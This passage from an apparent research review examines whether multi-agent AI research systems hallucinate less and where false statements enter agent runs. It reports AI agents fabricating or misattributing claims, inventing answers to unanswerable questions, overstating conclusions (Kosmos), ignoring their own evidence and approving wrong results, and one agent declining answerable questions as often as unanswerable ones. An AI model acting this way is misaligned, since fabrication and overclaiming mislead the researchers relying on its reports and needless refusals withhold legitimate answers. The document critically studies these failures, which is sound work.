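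The paper's own system, SilentGuard, gets that evidence by testing properties that must hold if a database is working correctly. For instance, adding a filter to a search should never increase the number of results. The scaffold then blocks answers that rest on suspect data, overriding the model if necessary. With faults in a quarter of the tasks, SilentGuard answered 67% of them and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with about 25% without protection. It avoided errors by declining to answer and did not recover the missing data.

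## Does a controlling agent with sub-agents err less than a single agent with the same tools?

A fair test of whether splitting the work reduces errors gives a single agent and a team of agents the same tools. Some claims that teams hallucinate less are based on comparing a team that has tools with a model that has none.

### TeLLAgent's hallucination test

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *TeLLAgent* that their chemistry agent "drastically reduced factual hallucinations". The agent pairs a planner that runs on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with an executor that runs on DeepSeek-V3.1 and has 30 tools. The planner checks each result and, if it isn't good enough, revises the plan or has the executor try another tool.

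For the hallucination test, materials experts wrote twelve questions about organic solar cells, which use carbon-based materials to turn light into electricity. One asks about the history of Y6, a well-known material in the field, and another about how to slow the degradation of the light-absorbing layer. Four materials scientists and two language models graded the answers out of 10 without knowing which system had written them. They scored factuality separately from faithfulness to the sources and the question. In one version of TeLLAgent, GPT-5 replaced both DeepSeek models:

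| System | Factuality | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| TeLLAgent (DeepSeek) | 8.86 | 8.91 |
| TeLLAgent (GPT-5) | 8.90 | 8.90 |
| SciToolAgent | 8.57 | 8.73 |
| ChemCrow | 8.15 | 8.35 |
| GPT-5 | 8.08 | 8.71 |

Sun and colleagues found that the DeepSeek version's lead in factuality was significant against both GPT-5 (p < 0.001) and SciToolAgent (p = 0.008), but its lead in faithfulness was not significant against either (p = 0.44 and 0.08, respectively). "Drastically" also seems too strong for a gain of 0.78 points over GPT-5. In the grading rubric, a score from 8 to 10 means no hallucination, and all five systems averaged above 8.

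The averages hide severe factual errors that GPT-5 made on three of the twelve questions. The two model graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, did not detect these errors, and GPT-4 also missed factual errors when it graded ChemCrow. The published factuality scores appear to combine the experts' and models' grades, so the experts' grades alone may show a wider gap between GPT-5 and TeLLAgent than the table does.

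A bigger problem is that the article never states which tools GPT-5 had. It calls the model "standalone GPT-5", which suggests that it had none. TeLLAgent could search the web, Wikipedia, the scientific literature and a database of 1,000 papers on organic solar cells. One of the questions that GPT-5 got badly wrong was what DeepAcceptor is. It is a prediction program that members of the same group published in 2024. A model working from memory might well be unable to answer this, but a single agent with a search engine could probably look it up.

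The GPT-5 version of TeLLAgent scored 8.90 and plain GPT-5 scored 8.08, so the gain doesn't come from the DeepSeek models. It could come from the tools, from the split between planner and executor, or from both. The hallucination test didn't include a single GPT-5 agent with the same 30 tools, which would have helped to separate these effects.

Sun and colleagues did compare TeLLAgent with a single agent on a different test. The minimum number of tool calls per task ranged from one to nine, and the agents had 5 to 25 tools to choose from. The planner and executor succeeded more often than the single agent at every level of difficulty. They also did better when both systems ran on the same older model, GPT-4. This is decent evidence that the split helps with long chains of tool calls, but the test measured task success, not how many false statements the agents made.

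The standard for each task was a list of expected tools. For a question about Y6's structure and history, this list included five tools, among them web search, Wikipedia and a literature search. An agent that found the right answer with a single search might have counted as a failure.

The causes of the single agent's failures also suggest that hallucination was a small part of the problem. Sun and colleagues report that the agent chose the wrong tool in 51% of failures and gave wrong or incomplete inputs in 21%. In another 19%, the tool failed or returned poor results. The agent misread a correct result in about 5% and called a nonexistent tool in about 2%.

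### A comparison with the same tools

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, from researchers at Google and MIT, is a much larger and better-controlled comparison. It covers 260 configurations, each a combination of one model, one benchmark and one way of organising the agents. The nine models came from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families. Every arrangement had the same tools, the same task prompts and the same budget for reasoning:

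- **Single agent:** one model does everything in one loop.
- **Independent agents:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Central control:** an orchestrator assigns work to three sub-agents and checks what they return.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate until they settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the sub-agents, which can also send messages to each other.

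The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change with central control or independent agents:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Central control | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
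| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The study's headline range, from +80.8% to −70.0%, comes from the top and bottom rows. The −70.0% is for independent agents, which have no controlling agent. The worst result with a controlling agent was −50.3%. On average, a controlling agent made practically no difference. Across all six benchmarks, systems with one succeeded 46.3% of the time, and the single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time.

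Records of individual runs help explain the extremes. In financial analysis, the orchestrator could have one sub-agent read news and regulatory decisions, another read company filings and a third look at operations. None had to wait for the others. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and covered less material.

Crafting has no such independent parts. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks on the grid and crafted the item. A team gave the recipe to one sub-agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third had a useful job, because the recipe was quick to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about the task.

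None of the six benchmarks is a scientific research task. Financial analysis is probably the closest to a literature review, because both gather evidence from separate sources. Other research questions are more like crafting. In the inhibitor example, each step depends on the one before, so three sub-agents would mostly wait for each other.

### What "error amplification" measures

The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and that central control limits this to 4.4. The first figure cannot mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed on 53% of the tasks.

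*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* in fact defines two measures. The task-level measure compares how often the team and the single agent fail:

$$A^{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}}, \qquad E = 1 - P,$$

where $P$ is the share of tasks completed successfully. The researchers put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall success rates give 0.630/0.534, or 1.18, for independent agents and 0.537/0.534, or 1.01, for central control.

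The 17.2 and the 4.4 are trace-level estimates, based on the tokens in each run's record, of how much extra work came from coordination failures between agents. They don't measure whether the final answers were right, and a team could waste a lot of work and still reach the right answer. The figure for independent agents is especially hard to interpret, since these agents never exchange messages and the study counts no coordination failures among them. The trace-level measure also didn't predict success on its own once the researchers controlled for other factors, such as efficiency.

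The study also measured factual errors, which are closer to hallucination. When agents checked each other's work or an orchestrator checked it, they made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, where the numbers are easy to check. Independent agents, which had no checks, made 4.6% more factual errors.

Central control also reduced some kinds of error. The rate of logical contradictions was 9.1%, compared with 12.3% to 18.7% for the baseline, and the rate of omitting facts the agents had already established was 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2%. An orchestrator that reads every agent's results therefore seems to catch some false or incomplete statements. Yet central control didn't raise the overall success rate, possibly because runs can fail without a false statement, for example when the agents run out of steps.

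### Many tools and strong models

The researchers also conclude that teams do worse on tasks with many tools. They attribute this to teams having to divide their reasoning budget. Each agent gets only a share and uses some of it to read and write messages. Teams with a controlling agent took 27.7 turns per task on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. An agent with little budget left may not be able to choose among many tools, fill in their inputs and interpret the results.

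This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. In a statistical model fitted to the 260 configurations, inefficiency did more damage when there were more tools (p = 0.002). However, the number of tools depends only on the benchmark, so the study effectively has only six data points on this question. When the researchers allowed for that, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.205). The individual results don't show a clear pattern either. On the office tasks, which had the most tools (16), central control lowered the success rate by only 1.2%, while the decentralised arrangement raised it by 5.6%. On the command-line tasks, which had only two tools, central control lowered the success rate by 19.2%.

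The study's other general finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The researchers call this their most robust result, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than that. The term for this ceiling is not significant after the correction (p = 0.105). The term that remains significant (p = 0.004) shows only that teams tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well.

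There is better support for the ceiling outside the statistical model. On the software and command-line benchmarks, the 45% rule matched the outcome in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers also tried three newer models on web research:

| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

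The best single agent gained the least from using a team. However, picking the best of four arrangements after seeing the results overstates the benefit of teams, and a gain of three points could easily be due to chance. If the pattern holds, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve, but they may still help with harder tasks.

### ChemGraph: small models on long calculations

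ChemGraph is the clearest case in chemistry where splitting the work helped. Its single agent and its executors have the same tools, and Pham and colleagues compared the two versions on reaction enthalpies and Gibbs free energies. Each task had ten reactions, and the scores are averages over three runs:

| Model | Enthalpy, single agent | Enthalpy, team | Free energy, single agent | Free energy, team |
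|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 77% | 20% | 93% |
| Claude-3.5-haiku | 57% | 90% | 80% | 97% |

GPT-4o, a larger model, averaged more than 83% on both tasks as a single agent. Splitting the work brought the small models to about that level, and Claude-3.5-haiku scored higher than GPT-4o on enthalpies. Each task had only ten reactions, but a rise from 17% to 77% is too large to attribute to chance alone.

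A third small model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored no more than 20% on either task as a single agent. It gained little from working as part of a team because it kept making mistakes in individual tool calls, which left the aggregator without some of the numbers it needed.

As a single agent, GPT-4o-mini got 93% of free energies right when the question was about one molecule, but it got only 20% of reactions right. Each reaction in this test has three or four substances, so if errors on each were independent, the model should get about 75% to 80% of reactions right. This estimate is rough because the molecules weren't the same in the two tests, but the gap is so large that something other than the number of calculations must have made the single agent worse.

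Pham and colleagues think the single agent erred because its context kept growing. Each calculation adds atomic coordinates and vibrational frequencies to the agent's history, although the final subtraction needs only one number per substance. With so much text, the model made wrong tool calls, hallucinated or copied the wrong values. The multi-agent system uses short summaries to keep that text out of the final step.

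If that is right, a simpler change might work as well. The scaffold could delete the coordinates and frequencies from a single agent's history after each calculation and keep only the energy. The published comparison doesn't test this, so it can't show whether the small models needed several agents or just less text.

These tasks also suit a team of agents unusually well. Every question has the same form, the calculations for different substances don't depend on each other, and the formula for combining the results is fixed. The planner therefore never has to find a new way to split the problem.

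### A team version of GeneGPT

*From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning*, from January 2026, replaces GeneGPT's single agent with a team called GenomAgent. One agent classifies the question, and another queries several databases at the same time. If a database returns a long web page, a third agent writes code to extract the relevant part. A final agent compares the results and writes the answer. On the same nine types of genomics question, GenomAgent scored 0.93 and GeneGPT 0.83. Running the whole benchmark cost $2.11 with GenomAgent and $10.06 with GeneGPT.

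However, GenomAgent and GeneGPT didn't have the same tools. GeneGPT used only the NCBI databases, while GenomAgent could also query a gene-name database and the UCSC genome browser. The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the improvement to particular design choices without an ablation.

Their attempt to reproduce GeneGPT shows how much else can affect the score. OpenAI had withdrawn the models that GeneGPT originally ran on, so the researchers rebuilt two of its versions with GPT-4o-mini. These are the average scores over the nine tasks:

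| Version of GeneGPT | Original | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Web address followed by an arrow | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| ReAct loop | 0.54 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o-mini didn't reliably write its calls in the arrow format, and the system sometimes got stuck in a loop without reaching an answer. The newer model did much better in the single-agent ReAct version. That version's score rose by 0.24 with a new model and a new implementation, more than twice GenomAgent's lead over the original GeneGPT.

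Most of the remaining errors in the ReAct version occurred because the NCBI databases didn't contain the expected answer or because a long response made the model lose track of the question. A single agent could solve the first problem by searching another database. The second also occurred in ChemGraph, and a separate agent that extracts the relevant part of the response could plausibly help.

GenomAgent's largest gain was on DNA sequences, where the score rose from 0.66 to 0.85. The researchers changed how they gave partial credit on one of these tasks, and they list the new scoring as one reason for the gain. They report grading both systems the same way, but their GeneGPT scores match those in the original GeneGPT paper. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more generous grading.

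### How teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues catalogued what goes wrong in such teams. They started with five systems and 150 tasks, and had human experts label the failures, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The collection now has 1,642 runs from seven systems, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports. It contains 14 types of failure in three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical:

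| Category | What goes wrong | Example in a research agent |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent breaks its instructions or has no clear rule for when to stop | A literature agent keeps searching after it has found the trial |
| Misalignment between agents | Agents restart the conversation, drift off the task or ignore each other's results | A sub-agent reports a compound's other name, but the next agent doesn't use it |
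| Verification | The check is missing, incomplete or wrong | A checker approves an energy from a simulation that crashed |

Several of these failures can lead to a false statement in the final answer. *LumiMAS* (2025) links hallucination to restarted conversations, agents that drift off the task and agents whose actions don't match their reasoning.

The catalogue doesn't show that teams fail more often than single agents, because a single agent can also ignore its instructions or skip a check. The failures depend on how the designers set up the team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that agents that each keep their own context don't lose conversation history, restart conversations or repeat steps in the way the catalogue describes.

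Verification seems particularly important. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents that investigate and diagnose problems. With Gemini-3-Flash as the base model, the agent approved an incorrect result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The other two models tested showed a similar gap. Some of this gap is almost guaranteed by definition, since a run that ends with a wrong answer has often passed a faulty check.

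In a forecasting experiment in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked in sequence to estimate the probability of an event. In one case, the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. A research system could make the same mistake if its literature agent returned a vague summary and the next agent treated it as an established result.

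Better models may not solve all of these problems. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as concluding that improvements in base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy". They also tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but found that these weren't enough on their own. Their first study dates from early 2025, though, and models have improved a great deal since then.

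### Which tasks and models benefit

Other comparisons also give mixed results. *MicroAgent* (2026) describes a team of agents that divides a large computer program into smaller services. When the researchers gave all the tools to a single agent, performance fell more than in any other ablation. *ToMAS* (2026) reviews earlier work, partly on software, and concludes that the simpler system generally performs better when both have the same cost and computation. Tran and Kiela's result on general-knowledge questions is consistent with this conclusion.

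*Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that designs a new team of agents for each scientific task. Mimosa runs the team, has a language model score the result and uses the score to improve the design. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the base model, it completed 43.1% of the 102 data-analysis tasks in ScienceAgentBench, which cover four scientific fields. Single agents and teams with a fixed design completed fewer. But Mimosa could revise its approach after feedback, which may explain part of its lead. The benefit also varied between base models.

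The results suggest that splitting the work helps most when the parts are independent and each produces a lot of text but only a short result. The model also has to be able to do each part but unreliable on the whole question. GPT-4o-mini on ChemGraph's reactions met all of these conditions. Qwen2.5-14B couldn't do the parts reliably, and the crafting tasks had no independent parts. A model that already answers most of the questions correctly has less to gain.

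A laboratory could judge whether sub-agents might help with its own questions by testing a single agent on each part separately and then on the whole questions. If the agent gets 95% of the individual parts right, it should get about 81% of four-part questions right when the errors are independent. A much lower score would suggest that the agent is losing track of the work, and that shorter contexts or sub-agents might help. If the score is close to 81%, better tools or checks on each part are more likely to help.

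There is less evidence on hallucination itself. TeLLAgent's hallucination test didn't hold the tools fixed, and ChemGraph's comparisons measured correct answers, not hallucination. The most relevant result from a comparison with the same tools is the 22.7% reduction in factual errors, which came from arrangements in which agents checked each other's work. Independent agents, which also divided the work among several models but didn't check each other, made slightly more factual errors than a single agent.

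## Where do false statements enter a run when the tools work?

A language model plans the searches, summarizes the results and writes the conclusions, and it can add a false or unsupported statement at any of these steps even when every tool returns correct data. Several groups have examined agents' reports and trajectories one statement at a time to find out which steps are worst.

### Kosmos: good analyses, weaker conclusions

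Kosmos, the system that runs up to ten tasks in parallel, comes mainly from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective, and it works for up to 12 hours. Its data-analysis sub-agents write and run code in notebooks, which keep code and output together. Its literature sub-agents search for papers and read them. An average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, which produce 42,000 lines of code and cover 1,500 papers.

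The sub-agents share summaries of their findings through a common record, which Mitchener and colleagues call a world model. When Kosmos judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports on its main findings, citing a notebook or a paper for every statement.

To test these reports, the researchers took 102 statements from three of them and sorted the statements by origin: a data analysis, the literature, or a synthesis of several results. Experts tried to reproduce the data-analysis statements with their own code and to confirm the literature statements from papers they found themselves. Mitchener and colleagues published only percentages, but just one set of counts fits all of them:

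| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36% to 77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71% to 86% |

With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate could be from about a third to three quarters. The gap between synthesis and the other two types combined is probably real (p ≈ 0.02 in Fisher's exact test). However, the test and the intervals assume that the statements are independent, and statements from the same report may share errors.

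The experts also judged synthesis statements by a different standard. They had to assume that the underlying results were correct and judge only whether the conclusion followed from them. The 42% that failed therefore reflect errors Kosmos made when interpreting its results, rather than errors carried over from a bad analysis. If each conclusion rested on one data-analysis statement, and errors in the two were independent, about half of the conclusions would be both well reasoned and based on a correct result.

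One rejected conclusion came from a study of mice whose brains were protected by cooling. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane lipids in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice that had the same treatment but stayed warm. Kosmos interpreted this as an adaptation to cold that could help preserve the membranes. The expert did not dispute the numbers, but objected that the difference might be too small to matter and that the untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%.

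In the same study, Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making new ones. It had found no strong correlation between the nucleotides and the raw materials for new ones. But the dataset recorded only the amount of each substance, not how fast the brain was producing it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos couldn't use such data to rule out new production.

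Kosmos may confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and evaluators noted that it tends to make excessively strong claims. Some errors came from the analysis itself. In one case, the agent apparently mixed up the values for some mice, which made a weak correlation look strong. The code ran properly, so a scaffold that checks only for execution errors would have missed the mistake.

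The experts judged whether statements were true without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos cited, so a correct statement with the wrong citation would have passed. The evaluation also didn't compare Kosmos with a single agent, so the results can't show whether dividing the work made it more or less accurate.

### A second look at Kosmos's discoveries

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, re-tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced from public data on radiation. Two of the hypotheses said that the activity of certain genes predicts how cells respond to radiation, and one said that a set of genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. The researchers compared Kosmos's genes with thousands of genes or sets of genes picked at random from the same data. One hypothesis named two genes, so there were four claims:

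| What Kosmos proposed as a predictor | Result | Random picks that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes, for the response of the gene p53's targets | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT, for genes that radiation turns down | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1, for genes that radiation turns up | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% |
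| Twelve genes, for the return of prostate cancer | Concordance of 0.613 in 248 patients (0.5 is chance) | 1.7% |

Nusrat and Nusrat rate the CDO1 result as well supported, the twelve-gene score as uncertain, and the DNA-repair hypothesis as false. The twelve genes ranked patients better than most random gene sets did, but 37% of the random sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients at least as strongly.

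Kosmos was wrong to present the DNA-repair hypothesis as a discovery, but calling the hypothesis itself false is probably too strong. With four cell lines, even a perfect rank correlation would have a p-value of 0.083, so the data could neither confirm the hypothesis nor rule it out.

The support for CDO1 may also be weaker than it looks. In a dataset of 20,000 genes, 0.39% is about 80 genes. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching through all of them, the search alone could have produced a correlation this high. A test on new data would settle this, but Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data as Kosmos. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, but they fit the pattern in the expert check, because the weak claims among them went beyond what correctly calculated numbers could support.

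### When a summary becomes the source

A record made of summaries can introduce errors, because a later agent may treat a summary as evidence. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a case in which a system called Xcientist attributed two findings about memory in AI agents to an earlier work, MACLA. The auditors traced the wording to a summary in Xcientist's evidence record. But the record contained no abstract, full text or search result from MACLA, so they couldn't tell whether the summary was accurate.

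Another system in the same audit, AI-Scientist-v2, wrote that a particular idea had not been tested separately in earlier methods. It had the abstracts of four related papers, and the audit rated the claim unverifiable because an abstract rarely lists every experiment. In the inhibitor example, an agent would make the same mistake if it read four abstracts about X-40 and reported that nobody had measured its toxicity.

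### Auditing plans, searches and summaries

A finished report can be checked for false statements, but it doesn't show where in the run they began. To trace them, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, audited the runs of six deep-research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report. Five are commercial products (Google Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok), and the sixth is an open-source system from Salesforce.

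The researchers describe each run as a loop in which the agent plans, searches and summarizes. They broke every question into separate requirements, every plan into single actions and every summary into single claims. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, sorts the errors into four categories:

- **Grounding:** the agent makes a claim that its sources don't support. This covers fabrication and misattribution, but a claim counts as misattributed only if another retrieved source supports it.
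- **Noise-induced:** the agent retrieves relevant evidence but doesn't use it.
- **Intent:** the agent plans an action that departs from the question (deviation) or ignores one of its requirements (neglect).
- **Propagation:** the agent plans an action based on an earlier false or unsupported claim.

Only grounding errors are hallucinations. The other categories are faults that can lead to one. For example, an agent may overlook a trial in its search results and then report that no such trial exists.

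| Error | Measured as | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Share of claims | 9.8% (Perplexity) | 15.1% (Grok) |
| Misattribution | Share of claims | 7.5% (OpenAI) | 21.4% (Salesforce) |
| Noise-induced | Score from 0 to 1 | 0.10 (Salesforce) | 0.48 (Grok) |
| Intent: deviation | Share of planned actions | 0.4% (Gemini) | 3.9% (OpenAI) |
| Intent: neglect | Share of requirements | 4.2% (OpenAI) | 28.5% (Salesforce) |
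| Propagation | Share of planned actions | 0.2% (Perplexity) | 1.8% (Qwen) |

The table excludes Grok from the last three rows because its website doesn't show its plans.

Fabrication and misattribution together account for 22% to 32% of claims, depending on the agent. Four of the six agents fall between 22% and 23%, although they differ in how much they fabricate and how much they misattribute. Errors in summaries were therefore common. Plans rarely departed from the question and more often left something out.

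Salesforce's system, which divides its work among several agents, had the highest rates of misattribution and neglect but the lowest noise-induced score. Zhan and colleagues think that score was low because the system retrieves less material. The systems differ in so many other ways that these results are weak evidence about the effect of using several agents.

These rates are higher than a typical user should expect, because the researchers chose the questions to provoke errors. They ran two other agents on a large pool of questions from three existing benchmarks and kept the 75 that produced the most errors. They made 25 more by changing a detail in an answerable question so that it had no answer. Most of the questions concern general web research rather than science.

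The automatic checker also makes mistakes. It was right on 87.3% of a standard set of scientific claims. If it wrongly rejects supported claims about as often as it errs overall, a good part of the measured fabrication could be checker error. It also had access only to the searches and reasoning that each product displays, so it would count a claim based on a hidden source as fabricated. The comparison between categories is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

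### Early findings get more weight

The agents used much less of what they found late in a run. Zhan and colleagues call this the anchor effect. They sorted the retrieved passages into clusters with similar content and ranked the clusters by relevance to the question. A cluster counted as used if any passage in it supported one of the agent's claims. Each unused cluster $c$ added a penalty of

$$P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c},$$

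where $S_c$ is its size, $R_c$ is its rank (1 for the most relevant) and $N_c$ is the number of less relevant clusters that the agent did use. The noise-induced score is the total penalty divided by the worst possible total.

The score tended to rise towards the end of a run, even when the later search results were more relevant. This would be a serious problem in research, where the best search terms often become clear only after some reading. An agent might first read that nobody has tested X-40, later retrieve a trial of AB-40, and still report the first finding. A less worrying explanation, which the score can't rule out, is that some late results repeat information the agent already has, so it has no reason to use them.

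Zhan and colleagues also found that agents ignored small clusters more often than large ones of similar relevance. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, agents ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. The researchers interpret this as a preference for repeated information, but some gap would appear even if agents chose passages at random, because a large cluster contains more passages and only one has to be used as support for the cluster to count as used.

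### Questions without an answer

DeepHalluBench includes 25 short questions that have an answer and 25 that don't. The correct response to the second group is to report that no answer exists. Zhan and colleagues published how many questions each agent got right and how often it declined to answer. The counts below follow from those rates:

| Agent | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
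|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Grok | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Salesforce's agent declined unanswerable questions most often, but it declined answerable ones just as often, so it showed no sign of telling them apart. Gemini answered every unanswerable question. The researchers describe OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents as more balanced, but Perplexity's declined more answerable questions than unanswerable ones. Only OpenAI's and Qwen's agents declined unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones, and with 25 questions in each group, even those differences could be due to chance.

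This matters for science because many research questions have no answer in the available sources. The searches may all work and return nothing useful, and the agent then has to report that it found no answer. When the commercial agents reached this point without an earlier error, they often made up a final answer.

### Do early errors cause later ones?

According to the table of error rates, at most 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier hallucination. But Zhan and colleagues, using a different measure, describe a "domino effect" in which early errors lead to later ones.

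If an agent claims without support that X-40 failed in a clinical trial and then plans a search for the reason, that search counts towards the 1.8% propagation rate. If it only repeats the claim in a later summary or uses it to support another claim, the rate stays the same because no planned action is involved. The domino analysis covers both cases, since it links two errors if the later one is an action based on the earlier one or if the earlier claim logically implies the later one.

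More than 57% of the errors that started such chains in Gemini's and OpenAI's runs came in the first third of the run. This figure doesn't measure how many errors belong to a chain. Early errors also have more time to be repeated. And because a claim implies itself, an agent that writes the same false claim in its notes and its report may produce a "chain" that contains only one repeated error.

The evidence suggests that unsupported claims often persist in agents' writing but rarely change their searches. The effect on a reader of the final report is much the same whether or not the searches change. In most of the agents, a wrong answer to a short question often followed a fabricated claim in an intermediate summary, so these summaries are a good place to check for errors before other steps rely on them.

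### Finding the step that went wrong

A checker that could point to the original error would let an agent go back and correct it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tested how well models can locate that error. They collected 693 trajectories from seven kinds of agent, averaging 7.6 steps each. In 443 of them, the agent gave a plausible but wrong answer. The questions covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and tool use.

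The responsible step $t^*$ is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have led to the right answer:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{the answer is wrong, but correcting step } t \text{ makes it right}\}.$$

Human annotators decided which step this was, with suggestions from language models. They initially agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases overall and 72.5% of the science cases, which suggests the task is hard even for people. They resolved their disagreements by discussion.

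Thirteen models then read the trajectories and tried to find the same step. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 41.1%, and random guessing would have scored 8.7%. The average over five commercial models varied with the type of error:

| Where the error began | Step correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 54.9% |
| A misleading message from the user | 47.9% |
| Retrieval | 34.6% |
| Planning | 26.9% |
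| Tool use | 11.6% |

Errors in tool use include missing calls and wrong inputs. Liu and colleagues suggest that these are hard to find because the checker must track the software's state as well as the text. An unsuitable cut-off in the inhibitor example would be one such error.

Longer runs were harder too. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Showing it the run one step at a time raised its overall score from 32.7% to 42.7%, still less than half, and used more than three times as many tokens. This slightly favours systems that check each step as they go.

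Models were also poor at detecting whether a run had gone wrong at all. GPT-5 classified 70.6% of runs correctly, only a little better than the 64% it would have scored by calling every run wrong.

The test is harder than ordinary checking. Liu and colleagues removed many of the easy cases by dropping every trajectory on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully agreed. The checkers also had only the record, while a checker inside an agent could repeat a search or rerun the code. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

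### Evidence that agents gather and then ignore

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined how agents use their own results. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains. In some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, the agent follows a known procedure, while in others it has to form and test hypotheses. One task of the second kind is to identify unknown metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and precipitates. The sample is limited, so the agent can't try everything.

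The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Under the simplest conditions, the best of them scored nearly perfectly on simulations and similar procedures. No agent reached 60% on the hardest versions of the ion task.

To study the reasoning, the researchers turned a sample of trajectories into diagrams:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the parts of each trajectory as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, a change of belief or a commitment to a conclusion.
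2. It then drew links between them, for example from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicts. Every label and link had to include a quotation from the trajectory.
3. The researchers searched the diagrams for set patterns, such as a piece of evidence that the agent never used.

On 25 trajectories that people also labelled, the model agreed with them 95.7% of the time, slightly more than the people agreed with each other (92.6%). Here is how often some of the patterns appeared:

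| Pattern | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| The agent never changed a belief | 71% |
| It gathered evidence and didn't use it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and didn't test it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after a result refuted it | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 68% is the share of trajectories in which agents ignored evidence, not the share of evidence they ignored. Some of the 74% of runs outside the 26% may have had nothing to refute, so agents didn't necessarily resist refutation in all of them.

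Unused evidence isn't always harmful either. It was most common in procedural tasks (82%), where agents did best, and least common in tasks that required hypotheses (60%). An agent that runs a simulation gets plenty of output it doesn't need. But if a flame test rules out sodium and the agent still reports sodium, its answer contradicts its own evidence. The headline figure includes both cases.

### Does the scaffold matter?

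Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated how much of an agent's success depends on its base model and how much on its scaffold. First they gave the models separate questions about each domain, to measure knowledge and reasoning. They estimated each ability $\theta$ from the chance that a model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}},$$

where $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. They then used these abilities, together with the task, the scaffold and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions, to predict which runs would succeed. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the prediction explained, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

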